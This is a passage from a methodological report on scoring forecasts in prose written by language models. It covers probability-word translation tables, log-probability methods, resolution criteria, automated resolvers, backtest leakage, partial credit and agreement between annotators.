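Looking up the expression in a table takes even less compute and gives the same answer every time. Duan and colleagues combined earlier studies into a table of 115 expressions, in which "likely" is 0.655, "very likely" 0.853 and "almost certain" 0.92. Organisations also publish tables to standardise their own reports. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces a NATO table in which "likely" means 60% to 90%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for anything above 66%.

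If a coder uses the midpoints of the official ranges, the choice of table has a large effect on prediction D, that the government loses its majority:

| Table | Number for "likely" | Penalty if D happens | Penalty if D fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 0.655 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| NATO | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| IPCC | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Mandel and Barnes found very good calibration, with some underconfidence, in the intelligence forecasts whose wording they could translate into numbers. But the choice of translation table can affect whether an author seems overconfident. If 85% of the events an author calls "likely" happen, the author looks underconfident under the NATO midpoint and slightly overconfident under a table that puts the word at 0.9.

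An official table gives the author's meaning only if the author was following it. An article in Policy Options about Mandel and Barnes's earlier study quotes forecasts with numbers in brackets, such as "very unlikely [1/10]", which make the intended meaning clear. A language model's training data probably included many official tables, but we have no reason to think the model follows any of them unless it is prompted to.

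Official tables are also a poor guide to what readers understand. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They then measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5% to 20%. An answer of 1% to 15% shares 10 of the 19 points that the two ranges cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words. It rose to 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets, but a link to the full table helped very little.

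A table based on how readers actually interpret the words is therefore a better choice. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood such tables better than the official ones. But even a good table gives every "likely" in a report the same number, whatever the context. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts to categories like those expressed by probability words, which consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

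Duan and colleagues also tried fitting a separate table to each model. They told models to use uncertainty expressions while answering exam-style questions, then chose the number for each expression that best predicted whether the answer was correct. For GPT-4o on one set of science questions, the fitted values were 0.677 for "almost certain", 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.000 for "likely". The researchers conclude that models use these words differently from people. That may be true, but the zero for "likely" looks more like a result of having few examples, as does the 0.355 shared by several unrelated expressions.

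A fitted table would be unsuitable here even with plenty of data, because it assigns each word a probability based on how often the author was right when using it. Any author would then look well calibrated, including one who wrote "almost certain" about events that happened half the time.

### Token log-probabilities

A language model generates text in tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Some providers let users see the logarithms of these probabilities. Soru and Marshall (2025) used them in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* to get a more precise forecast than the model's single answer.

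Their system generated 150 forecasts on 15 topics from recent news trends. It then asked GPT-4o how probable each event was and took a weighted average of every number the model might have given:

P = Σ exp(wᵢ) Pᵢ / Σ exp(wᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is a possible answer and wᵢ is the log-probability of its token. Suppose the model would answer 60% with probability 0.5, 70% with probability 0.3 and 80% with probability 0.2. Its most probable answer is 60%, but the weighted average is 67%. The spread of the possible answers also measures how unsettled the estimate is.

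The system generated the forecasts in February 2024, and Soru and Marshall checked them about 240 days later. They used half of the valid forecasts to correct the system's calibration and tested it on the other 72. Its Brier score was 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o on its own.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the log-probabilities, because the full system also searched for news and had its calibration corrected. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the system must have estimated the probabilities after part of the forecast period had passed, and the paper doesn't explain how the system kept later news out of the search.

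Soru and Marshall's system doesn't use a forecast's wording. It would give the same probability to "the government will lose its majority" and "the government might lose its majority" if it asked about the same event and date. The result is the forecast the model gives when questioned, which is useful to compare with a probability inferred from the wording but can't replace it.

The log-probabilities of the words in a report measure how predictable each word was given the text before it. A high probability for the token "likely" in "the government is likely to lose" therefore doesn't show that the model expects the government to lose.

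### Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a model's answers so that their wording better matches how often they are correct. The system first estimates the confidence of an answer and corrects that estimate using questions with known answers. It then looks up hedging phrases that express the corrected confidence, and another model rewrites the answer to include them.

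The first stage is relevant here because it can use three different estimates of confidence:

- **Linguistic confidence:** three small language models each read the answer three times and rate how confident it sounds.
- **Token probability:** the original model answers the question 20 times, and the system groups answers with the same meaning. It then averages the token probabilities within each answer in the largest group.
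- **Semantic uncertainty:** the system uses the share of the 20 answers that fall into the largest group.

Only linguistic confidence is an inferred probability. The other two estimate the original model's intrinsic confidence, which the section on honesty discusses. For Norland, measuring semantic uncertainty would mean generating 20 reports and counting those in which the government loses. That share isn't a reliable forecast, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer most of the time, as Pham and Cunningham's Oscar stories showed.

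Yeh and colleagues represent each estimate as a distribution instead of a single number, which helps with cases like the Turkish safe haven. They fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to the ratings. Its mean μ is the average reading, and its concentration κ shows how closely the readers agree:

κ = μ(1 − μ) / variance − 1

If the average reading is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.05, κ is 83. If the standard deviation is 0.2, κ is about 4. A coder could assign more readers to predictions with a low κ. However, nine ratings from three models are less informative than ratings from nine people, because ratings from the same model tend to be similar.

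Rewriting worked best when it started from semantic uncertainty, which reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on the three sets of questions, compared with 38% to 43% for linguistic confidence. These questions had known answers, so the results may not carry over to forecasts. The same three small models also rated the hedging phrases and judged the rewritten answers, so people reading those answers might see less improvement, although Yeh and colleagues did compare the models' ratings with human ones.

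The rewritten text shouldn't be used to judge the original author. Its hedges come from a system that has learned from the author's past mistakes, so a good score would reflect both the author and the system.

### Whose probability each source measures

| Source of the number | Whose probability it measures |
|---|---|
| Several human readers | What those readers think the text expresses |
| A language model as reader | What that model thinks the text expresses, possibly mixed with its own belief |
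| A table built from surveys | What the average person surveyed takes the word to mean |
| An official table | What the organisation has decided the word should mean |
| Log-probabilities of numerical answers | What the model that answers the question believes |
| Agreement between repeated answers | How consistently the author model gives the same answer |

Human readers remain the standard for scoring a report as its audience would understand it. A sensible compromise for a large project is to have people read a random sample of the predictions, compare a model's readings with theirs, and use the model for the rest if the two agree closely. Log-probabilities and repeated answers belong in a separate column, for comparison with the inferred probability.

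### Statements without a probability word

Readers may assign "The government will claim the credit" a probability below 1, even though it contains no hedge. In Lehner and colleagues' study, readers gave the unhedged statements about Kirkuk and Syria average probabilities of 0.88 and 0.85, and across all 14 documents they seldom interpreted a forecast as completely certain.

Tables are little help with such statements. Duan and colleagues' table includes "certain" (0.962) and "definite" (0.99) but has no entry for "will". Teigen and Juanchich (2024) point out that researchers have rarely compared predictions marked as "certain" with plain ones, so giving a bare "will" the same number as "certain" would be a guess.

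The choice matters most when a prediction fails:

| Reading of "will" | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it fails | Average if 80% happen | Average if 95% happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.183 | 0.048 |
| 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.163 | 0.058 |

If 80% of an author's plain statements come true, reading them as 0.85 gives a better score than reading them as 0.95 or 1.0. The best of the three readings is 0.95 if between 90% and 97.5% come true, and 1.0 if more than 97.5% do. A coder who picks the number after seeing the outcomes can therefore improve or worsen the author's score.

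No single probability is right for every "will". If a report begins by saying that it describes only the most probable of several futures, that sentence weakens every plain statement after it. Readers, whether human or model, should therefore see the whole document. Presupposed predictions, such as "the June election", may also deserve a higher probability than asserted ones, because the author treats them as settled.

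Readers should judge each plain statement individually where possible. If there are too many, they can judge a random sample from each type of text, and the coder can use each type's average for the rest. The coder should also label the statements that have no probability word and recalculate the score with all of them set to 1.0, then 0.95, then 0.85. If the battery opens late but everything else in the Norland sentence happens, and "likely" is still read as 0.7, the three scores are 0.218, 0.200 and 0.176.

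This check is especially important when comparing a model that hedges with one that writes plainly. The hedging model's score depends largely on how people read its words, while the plain model's score depends mainly on the number the coder chose for "will". If changing that number changes which model scores better, we can't tell from the evidence which is the better forecaster.

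## Establishing whether each prediction came true

Coders can check factual commitments at once, using sources from the day the model wrote the report. If Norland's government loses its majority a month later, the claim that it had one is still correct. To check a prediction, coders have to wait until its deadline.

A statement can look like a prediction even though the event it describes has already happened. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, where they turned news articles into forecasting questions, because newspapers sometimes report events late. They had a model search for the earliest date on which each answer was known. The same check is useful for a report. If the Norland report states that the regulator "will approve" the battery, but the regulator approved it the month before, the statement is an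 outdated claim about the past, and scoring it as a successful forecast would overstate the model's forecasting ability.

### Writing resolution criteria

Predictions in prose seldom include the date, threshold and source needed to judge whether they came true. Coders have to add whatever is missing, and each addition can change what is being predicted.

Prediction B says that evening power prices will have begun to fall before the battery opens. A coder who wants a firm deadline might change this to "by spring 2027", because that is when the author expects the opening. If "by spring" means by the end of May, the two versions compare as follows:

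| What happens | "Before the battery opens" | "By spring 2027" |
|---|---|---|
| Prices begin to fall in April; the battery opens in May | True | True |
| Prices begin to fall in June; the battery opens in July | True | False |
| The battery opens in March; prices begin to fall in April | False | True |
| Prices begin to fall in April; the battery never opens | Unclear | True |

The author wrote the first version, so coders should keep it. If the opening slips to July, the delay already counts against the author under prediction A, and the rewritten B would count it again. If the battery opens in March, scoring the rewritten B would miss the author's mistake about the order of events.

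Prepositions can also affect whether a prediction counts as true. A question-writing prompt in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) distinguishes "by" a month, which covers the whole period from now until then, from "in" a month, which covers only that month. A price fall in February would satisfy a prediction that the price will fall "by March" but not one that it will fall "in March".

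B also needs a definition of "begun to fall". Comparing April's prices with those of December, when the model wrote the report, would make the prediction too easy if Norland's prices drop every spring as people turn off their heating. Comparing them with the previous April avoids this. A complete entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for prediction B |
|---|---|
| Original wording | "When Norland's grid battery opens next spring, evening power prices will already have begun to fall" |
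| Event | The average price from 5 to 9 p.m. in the last full month before the opening is lower than in the same month a year earlier |
| Deadline | The first day on which the battery supplies power commercially |
| Source | The grid operator's hourly price data |
| If the battery hasn't opened by the end of 2028 | B lapses, and A counts as the only failure |
| Added by the coder | The hours, the comparison month, the meaning of "opens" and the 2028 limit |

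The last row shows how much of the test the coder supplied. If another reasonable comparison month would reverse the verdict, the coder should say so.

Coders should set the criteria before anyone knows the outcome, because somebody who has already seen the price data could choose the comparison that makes B true, perhaps without meaning to. Coders should also keep the original wording beside the criteria, so that anyone can check that the two match. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the following year, never edits a prediction's wording after publication.

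### A large test of automated resolution

Resolving predictions by hand is slow. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) reports that an expert with AI assistance needed an average of 13 minutes per question. At that rate, checking 100 reports with 50 predictions each would take more than 1,000 hours.

Bosse and colleagues automated both the writing of questions and their resolution:

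1. In autumn 2025, web-searching agents read 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and proposed 14,073 rough questions about the rest of the year.
2. Another agent expanded each one into a full question, with definitions, dates and a source.
3. Separate agents rated each question's quality, its ambiguity and whether an agent would be able to resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three went forward. After the removal of duplicates, 1,499 remained, or 11% of the drafts.
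4. In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, which then went to a fourth agent running Claude Opus 4.5.

The prompt required the resolving agents to interpret the criteria extremely literally, list the searches they had used, give an argument that would convince somebody who had just lost money betting on the question, and identify the weakest step in that argument. The system resolved 436 questions as "yes" and 1,058 as "no", and annulled five as impossible to settle.

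To estimate the error rates, an expert forecaster carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions. The expert concluded that three should be annulled. The system had missed two of those and given the wrong answer to two other questions, so it made four errors in total.

Bosse and colleagues began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, which has the effect of adding one success and one failure to the sample. Their estimates are therefore

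share of questions needing annulment = (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%

share of wrong resolutions = (4 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%

From these come the paper's headline figures, that about 96% of the questions were unambiguous and the system resolved about 95% of them correctly.

The generated questions are probably about as clear as those on Metaculus, which is impressive for an automated system. According to the paper, the first figure (3.9%) is better than that of Metaculus, which has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, but the evidence for this is weak. The 95% interval for the 3.9% estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so it includes the Metaculus rate. When other expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the generated questions, they rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

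Even a 5% error rate can distort measured calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated author gives a probability of 0.9 to many events, and a resolver reverses 5% of the outcomes at random. Only 86% of the events will then seem to have happened, so the author will look overconfident, and the expected Brier score will rise from 0.090 to 0.122.

### Why a different test found more errors

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, got a less encouraging result. Three models resolved 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and their verdicts were scored against Kalshi's own decisions. The best way of combining the verdicts was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "no". Accuracy was 93% on sports questions but only 58% on questions about companies.

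The models in this test all received the same results from a single query, up to ten sources, and couldn't search further if those didn't contain the answer. They were also weaker than the models Bosse and colleagues used, and nobody had selected the questions for being easy for an agent to resolve. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

A majority vote among three models was right 82.9% of the time. Three models with an accuracy of 82% would reach about 91% if their mistakes were independent, but these models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

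Agreement was still a useful signal. When all three models agreed and their average confidence was high, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. When they split two to one, they were right only 57.8% of the time. A project could therefore send the other questions to human judges and accept the confident unanimous verdicts after a person checks a random sample of them.

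### Grading free-form answers

Both tests used yes/no questions. Chandak and colleagues instead trained a model, OpenForecaster, on open-ended questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives a name and a probability that the name is right.

A second model then compares the answer with the one in a news article and decides whether they mean the same thing, so "Geoffrey Hinton" matches "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". Chandak and colleagues used one grading model in training and another in testing. The two models agreed on about 97% of answers, and a manual check found their grades accurate at least 95% of the time.

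The score combines this verdict with the stated probability q. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so higher is better, unlike with the ordinary Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

This reaches its maximum, p², when q equals p. The forecaster therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability honestly.

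The grading is reliable partly because the answers are short, usually one to three words, and the question writers excluded numbers. Chandak and colleagues also filtered the test set from 1,000 questions to 302 by keeping those that a model with web search could answer, removing those whose answers had been known too early, and checking the rest by hand. They did not attempt long-form forecasts because, they write, "it is unclear how to grade these".

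### Why sentences from prose are harder to resolve

People who write forecasting questions can choose events that will be easy to check. Bosse and colleagues prompted the agent that refined their questions to use a date instead of asking whether one event will happen before another. They also encouraged it to replace a broad event, such as a war between China and Taiwan, with a narrow sign of it, such as ten missiles fired within 24 hours. The agent could also change a numerical threshold to make the outcome more uncertain. Staying faithful to the rough question was desirable but secondary.

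This is good advice for writing questions, but a coder who followed it would score predictions that the author never made. Prediction B is that one event will come before another, and the coder must keep it in that form. "The government will claim the credit" would be easier to resolve as "the energy minister will mention lower prices in a press release", but the original would also come true if the prime minister claimed the credit in an interview.

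Question writers can also discard drafts that don't work. Bosse and colleagues kept only about one in nine, but a coder who dropped eight of every nine predictions in a report would not be scoring the report as a whole. Lehner and colleagues' judges determined an outcome for only 187 of the 237 events taken from prose, while the expert who checked Bosse's questions would have annulled three in 100. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is rough, but until somebody tests this directly, the 95% accuracy is best treated as an upper limit for predictions taken from a report.

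### Future information in backtests

Waiting for outcomes takes months or years. A backtest avoids the wait by having a current model write a report as if it were January 2025, then scoring the report immediately. This works only if the model writing the report knows nothing that happened after that date. The judge who resolves the predictions does need later information.

Web search can leak answers even when results are filtered by date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions, asking for pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page revealed the answer. Some sites had updated an old article, others showed recent headlines beside it, and some displayed the wrong date. A page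 could also leak the answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 listed no war, which nearly settled whether there would be one by 2024.

Pages that gave the answer or a strong hint made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b much more accurate. On 93 questions for which Google had returned such a page, the model's Brier score was 0.244 without any search results, 0.242 with only clean ones, and 0.108 with only the pages that gave the answer or a strong hint. Anyone who relied on the date filter would have credited the model with considerable skill, although without those pages it did hardly better than answering 50% every time.

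*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a stricter setup that combines the search engine's date filter with a model that checks the results for leaks. The setup also puts date limits on other tools, such as stock-price data, and blocks the sites that would settle the question. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a stored copy of the web from the right date, which removes the problem of updated pages.

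The model's training data can also leak outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a published training cutoff is only a guideline. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a US–China summit in November 2023 when the prompt said its cutoff was later. It may have guessed, because the press had already discussed the visit. The model's release date is a safer limit on what it knows, provided nobody has since added newer facts to its system prompt.

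This kind of leak is hard to detect from scores. The usual check is whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than on events after it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their cutoffs. None of the models could have memorised an answer, yet four did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the months just after the cutoff than about later ones, and this produces the same pattern in the scores as a leak.

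Even a partial leak has a large effect. Suppose that without leaked information, a model would give an event a probability of 0.4. If the event happens, the squared error is 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.7, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie measure a leak by looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or by comparing the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff. They found no significant leak in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check, so an existing backtest may still be useful. But it is much simpler to have the model write its report today and wait to see which predictions come true.

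### Judges who know the forecast

The judge should see only the resolution criteria, not the prediction's original wording. A judge who has read "the government will claim the credit" may look for a quotation that fits. Lehner and colleagues kept the document from their outcome judges for the same reason. The original wording should stay in the record for anyone who later wants to challenge the verdict.

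The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and tells readers to treat the partial successes "with appropriate suspicion". It publishes a reason for every verdict, so readers can check whether the grading is generous, but the incentive to grade generously remains. For the same reason, a model that wrote a report shouldn't judge whether the report's predictions came true.

Judges should also reach their verdicts separately. When Kota let the three models read one another's reasoning and reconsider, accuracy fell to about 76%. Kota attributes the drop to confident models leading others to change correct answers, but the figures don't fully support this. Only 88 answers changed, and 43 of those changes were improvements, so the net loss was two answers. The discussion used different prompts from the independent test, which may explain more of the drop. Either way, the discussion took extra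 computation without improving accuracy.

### Missing evidence and early verdicts

Automated judges often conclude that an event did not happen because they found no evidence that it did. One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500 share index would exceed 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of the year. It did, but the search had returned only old forecasts. All three models answered "no" because none of the sources reported that the index had passed that level.

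When a search finds no report of an event, it is sometimes reasonable to infer that the event didn't happen. Bosse and colleagues point out that we would certainly have heard if the US had attacked Greenland. But they also asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list under certain orders. Few newspapers would report that, and the Gemini agents got the question wrong because they found no mention of the additions.

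A judge should therefore answer "no" only after checking a source that would have recorded the event, such as the sanctions list itself. For prediction E, that might mean reading all of the government's press releases and the main interviews from the weeks around the battery's opening. If no such source is available, the judge should answer "can't tell". This option has to be explicit, because the Gemini agents on their own would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions.

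The source should also show how things stood at the deadline. One question asked whether the US transport department would list certain grants on its website between October and December 2025. Gemini stopped after finding a "last updated" date from that period on the current page. With some prompts, Opus found archived copies from those months.

Judges can also reach a verdict too soon. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Spicer's model graded a prediction for 2030. A program can prevent this by checking that the deadline has passed before requesting a verdict.

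Predictions that come true early are less straightforward to score. Suppose a report makes ten predictions for 2030, each with a probability of 0.6, and six of them will eventually come true, three by the end of 2027. A coder who scores only the predictions settled by then will find three, all correct, with a Brier score of 0.16. The score for all ten in 2030 will be 0.24. Early scoring misses most failures because a prediction that something will happen by 2030 usually can't fail until then.

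The same mistake has appeared in benchmarks. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is 2025 and assumes the question has been resolved can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer. They propose using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. For a report, this means leaving a prediction out of the score until its deadline has passed, even if it has already come true.

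### Partial credit

Many predictions turn out to be nearly right. The State of AI Report calls a prediction "partial" if it was right about the direction but failed a specific condition, for instance because another company did what the authors had expected. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 that it has graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate depends on how the partials count:

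| Treatment of partials | All 69 predictions | The 10 from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as misses | 48% | 20% |
| Leave out | 59% | 40% |
| Count as half | 57% | 45% |
| Count as hits | 67% | 70% |

The report gives both the strict figure of 48% and the half-credit figure of 57%. The choice between them affects the whole record moderately but the 2025 predictions greatly, because half of those were partials. By the strict count, 2025 was much worse than 2024, when five out of ten predictions were hits, but the two years are equal if partials count as hits.

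Half credit also changes what a Brier score measures. Suppose a prediction has a 50% chance of coming true, a 30% chance of being partly right and a 20% chance of failing. If a partly right prediction counts as an outcome of 0.5, the forecast with the best expected score is 50% + 0.5 × 30%, or 65%. An author who said 50% would score worse on average than one who said 65%. Spicer avoids this problem by grading correctness from 0 to 2, and considers Brier scores inappropriate for texts of this kind, but such grades can't show whether the author was overconfident.

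A better solution is to keep counting near misses, such as a battery that opens in July, as failures in the main score and to report a second score that gives them half credit, as the State of AI Report does. Near misses are also worth recording because they often have something in common. That report's misses were mostly about timing. For example, in 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. The prediction was wrong in 2019 but looked prescient by 2022.

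### Predictions that nobody can settle

People sometimes disagree about whether a prediction came true even when all the facts are available. In 2025, traders on Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the argument that followed over whether this was a suit. People holding a particular digital token voted on the question and decided that it wasn't.

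The easy way to deal with such predictions is to leave them out, but this rewards vague writing. Suppose two authors forecast the same ten events, readers take every forecast to express a probability of 0.8, and six of the events happen. The first author writes precisely, so all ten predictions can be resolved, and the Brier score is 0.280. The second writes things like "relations will cool", and for three of the four failures nobody can say whether the prediction was wrong. The vague author's score depends on what happens to those three:

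| Treatment of the three undecidable predictions | Vague author's Brier score |
|---|---|
| Count as an outcome of 0.5 | 0.115 |
| Leave out | 0.126 |
| Give each a fixed penalty of 0.25, as for a forecast of 50% | 0.163 |
| Count as failures | 0.280 |

Leaving these predictions out more than halves the vague author's score, even though both authors expected the same things with the same confidence. Counting them as half right helps the vague author even more.

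Counting all undecidable predictions as failures would remove the vague author's advantage, but would be unfair when the author isn't to blame. One of the three questions that Bosse's expert would have annulled was clear, but a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Judges should record why they couldn't decide. If the prediction was clear and the source failed, coders can leave it out and report that they did. If the wording was at fault, they should report the range of possible scores. For the vague author, this runs from 0.100 if all three predictions came true to 0.280 if they all failed. Where a ranking needs a single number, the fixed penalty is a reasonable compromise, though it still favours the vague author somewhat.

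Coders can flag some undecidable predictions when they write the criteria, but they will miss others. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had led to disputes, and asked which ones would. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Once a dispute had begun, models with web search did much better, and the best agreed with the final vote in 89.6% of 259 cases. This shows they can predict how voters will read a rule, which isn't quite the same as knowing what the rule means. Since coders can't always tell in advance which predictions will be undecidable, they should decide how to score them when they write the criteria.

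## Measuring and handling disagreement between annotators

Two careful people can follow the same instructions and still give a report different scores. They may disagree about what counts as a prediction, where to split a sentence, what probability the wording expresses, or what happened. Annotators produce a different kind of answer at each of these points, so each needs its own measure:

| Point of disagreement | What each annotator produces | Suitable measure |
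|---|---|---|
| What counts | A label for each sentence | Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa |
| Where to split | A list of claims | F1 score between the two lists |
| What probability | A number for each claim | Intraclass correlation, plus each reader's average |
| What happened | True, false or "can't tell" | Share of matching verdicts, kappa, and how often judges can't tell |

The F1 score can measure agreement on how to split text into predictions because, unlike kappa, it doesn't require both coders to label the same items. Suppose one coder lists the Norland predictions as A to E, and another merges A and B into one. Three predictions match, which is 3/5 of the first list and 3/4 of the second, so the F1 score is 0.67.

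Agreement at one step isn't evidence of agreement at the others. Lehner and colleagues gave all their readers the same list of events, so the readers' agreement doesn't show whether other coders would have produced that list. Two teams that each did the whole job would probably disagree more than any single agreement figure suggests. The best check is to have a second team repeat every step on a few reports.

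### Agreement in three studies

Metropolitansky and Larson had annotators label which of 6,490 sentences from Copilot's answers contained a verifiable factual claim. Three annotators practised on nine answers, discussed their disagreements, and did the same with nine more. Two of them then independently labelled each of the remaining 378 answers. Agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.44 on the first nine answers to 0.54 on the next nine and 0.72 on the rest.

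Practice and discussion probably improved agreement, although each round used different answers and the practice rounds were small. In the final round, both annotators were confident about 82% of the sentences, and alpha for those was 0.86. If the mix of labels was similar in the other 18%, alpha there was about 0.08, which is hardly better than chance. Asking annotators how confident they are is an easy way to find the sentences that need a second look.

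The guidelines classed speculation about the future as unverifiable, so these figures don't show that people can agree on predictions. Full Fact's alpha was only 0.53 when predictions counted as claims.

*Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* reports a kappa of 0.75 between GPT-4o and people on whether tweets were predictive. About 36% of the tweets were, so random labelling at that rate would produce 54% agreement, and a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to about 88% agreement. This doesn't show how well two people would agree with each other.

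For probabilities, the best figures come from Lehner and colleagues. Three readers all gave a probability for 201 events, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70. For 50 events that six readers rated, it was 0.62. Both figures describe the reliability of a single reader. The standard formula for the average of k readers is

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the single-reader figure. For three readers at 0.70, it gives 0.88.

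Averaging doesn't remove differences in readers' habits, however, and these can change how well the documents' authors appear to have judged their confidence. One reader's probabilities averaged 0.711 and another's 0.619, while about 61% of the events with a known outcome happened. The first reader's figures make the authors look about ten points too confident, while the second's make them look almost exactly right. The comparison is rough because the averages and outcomes cover slightly different sets of events.

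When two outcome judges both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. Because 61% of the events happened, chance would produce about 53% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.56.

Ranking these results by size would be misleading. The judges' 79% is not corrected for chance, and with a correction it is clearly worse than the tweet study's 0.75. The intraclass correlation also depends on how varied the forecasts are. If readers are equally precise on two reports, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation will be 0.86 for a report whose probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25, but only 0.50 for one whose probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1.

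The studies also left out different hard cases. The readers' figure excludes events that any reader left blank, and the judges' figure excludes events on which either judge had no opinion. A project should report its own agreement at each point, along with the number of cases it left out.

### Correcting for errors in the outcomes

If two judges disagree about whether an event happened, at least one of them is wrong. Lehner and colleagues used the rate of agreement to estimate how often a judge was right. Suppose each judge is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

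A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With 79% agreement, each judge is right about 88% of the time. The equation has a second solution, 12%, which would mean the judges were usually wrong. Choosing the larger solution assumes they do better than chance.

The next step is to correct the frequency of events. If the true share that happened is t, a judge will correctly mark ta of the events as true and wrongly mark (1 − t)(1 − a) of them as true. The observed share is therefore

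o = ta + (1 − t)(1 − a)

and solving for t gives

t = (o + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

If judges who are 90% accurate find that 70% of events happened, the true share is probably 75%.

Random errors pull the observed share towards 50%, so the correction moves it back away from 50%. This usually makes a confident author look better calibrated. In the study's 0.9 group, judges marked 80% of the events as true. With a judge accuracy of 88%, the formula raises this to 90%, which would be perfect calibration.

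The researchers' own corrected figure was only 84%, because they accounted for the number of judges behind each verdict. If each judge is 88% accurate and an event is equally likely to have happened or not, a verdict that two judges agree on is right about 98% of the time, so those events need much less correction. Across all 187 events, the correction made little difference to the results.

A similar correction works for the Brier score. If a judge reverses an outcome, the squared error changes from (1 − p)² to p² or the other way round. With an error rate of e = 1 − a, the corrected score is

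(observed score − e × S) / (1 − 2e)

where S is the average of p² + (1 − p)² over all the predictions. An author who gives every event 0.8 and gets an observed score of 0.20 from judges who are 88% accurate has a corrected score of about 0.16.

These formulas assume that the judges are equally accurate, that their errors are independent, and that they are as good at recognising events that happened as events that didn't. They also assume that accuracy is the same for confident and hesitant forecasts.

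Automated judges often break the assumption about the two kinds of event, because they tend to answer "no" when they find no evidence. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general formula:

t = (o + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the judge's accuracy on events that happened and q₀ is its accuracy on those that didn't. If the two are equal, this is the same as the earlier formula. Suppose a judge misses 20% of the events that happened and wrongly confirms 2% of those that didn't. If it marks 70% of events as true, the share that actually happened is 87%. The earlier formula, using the judge's average accuracy of 89%, would give 76%.

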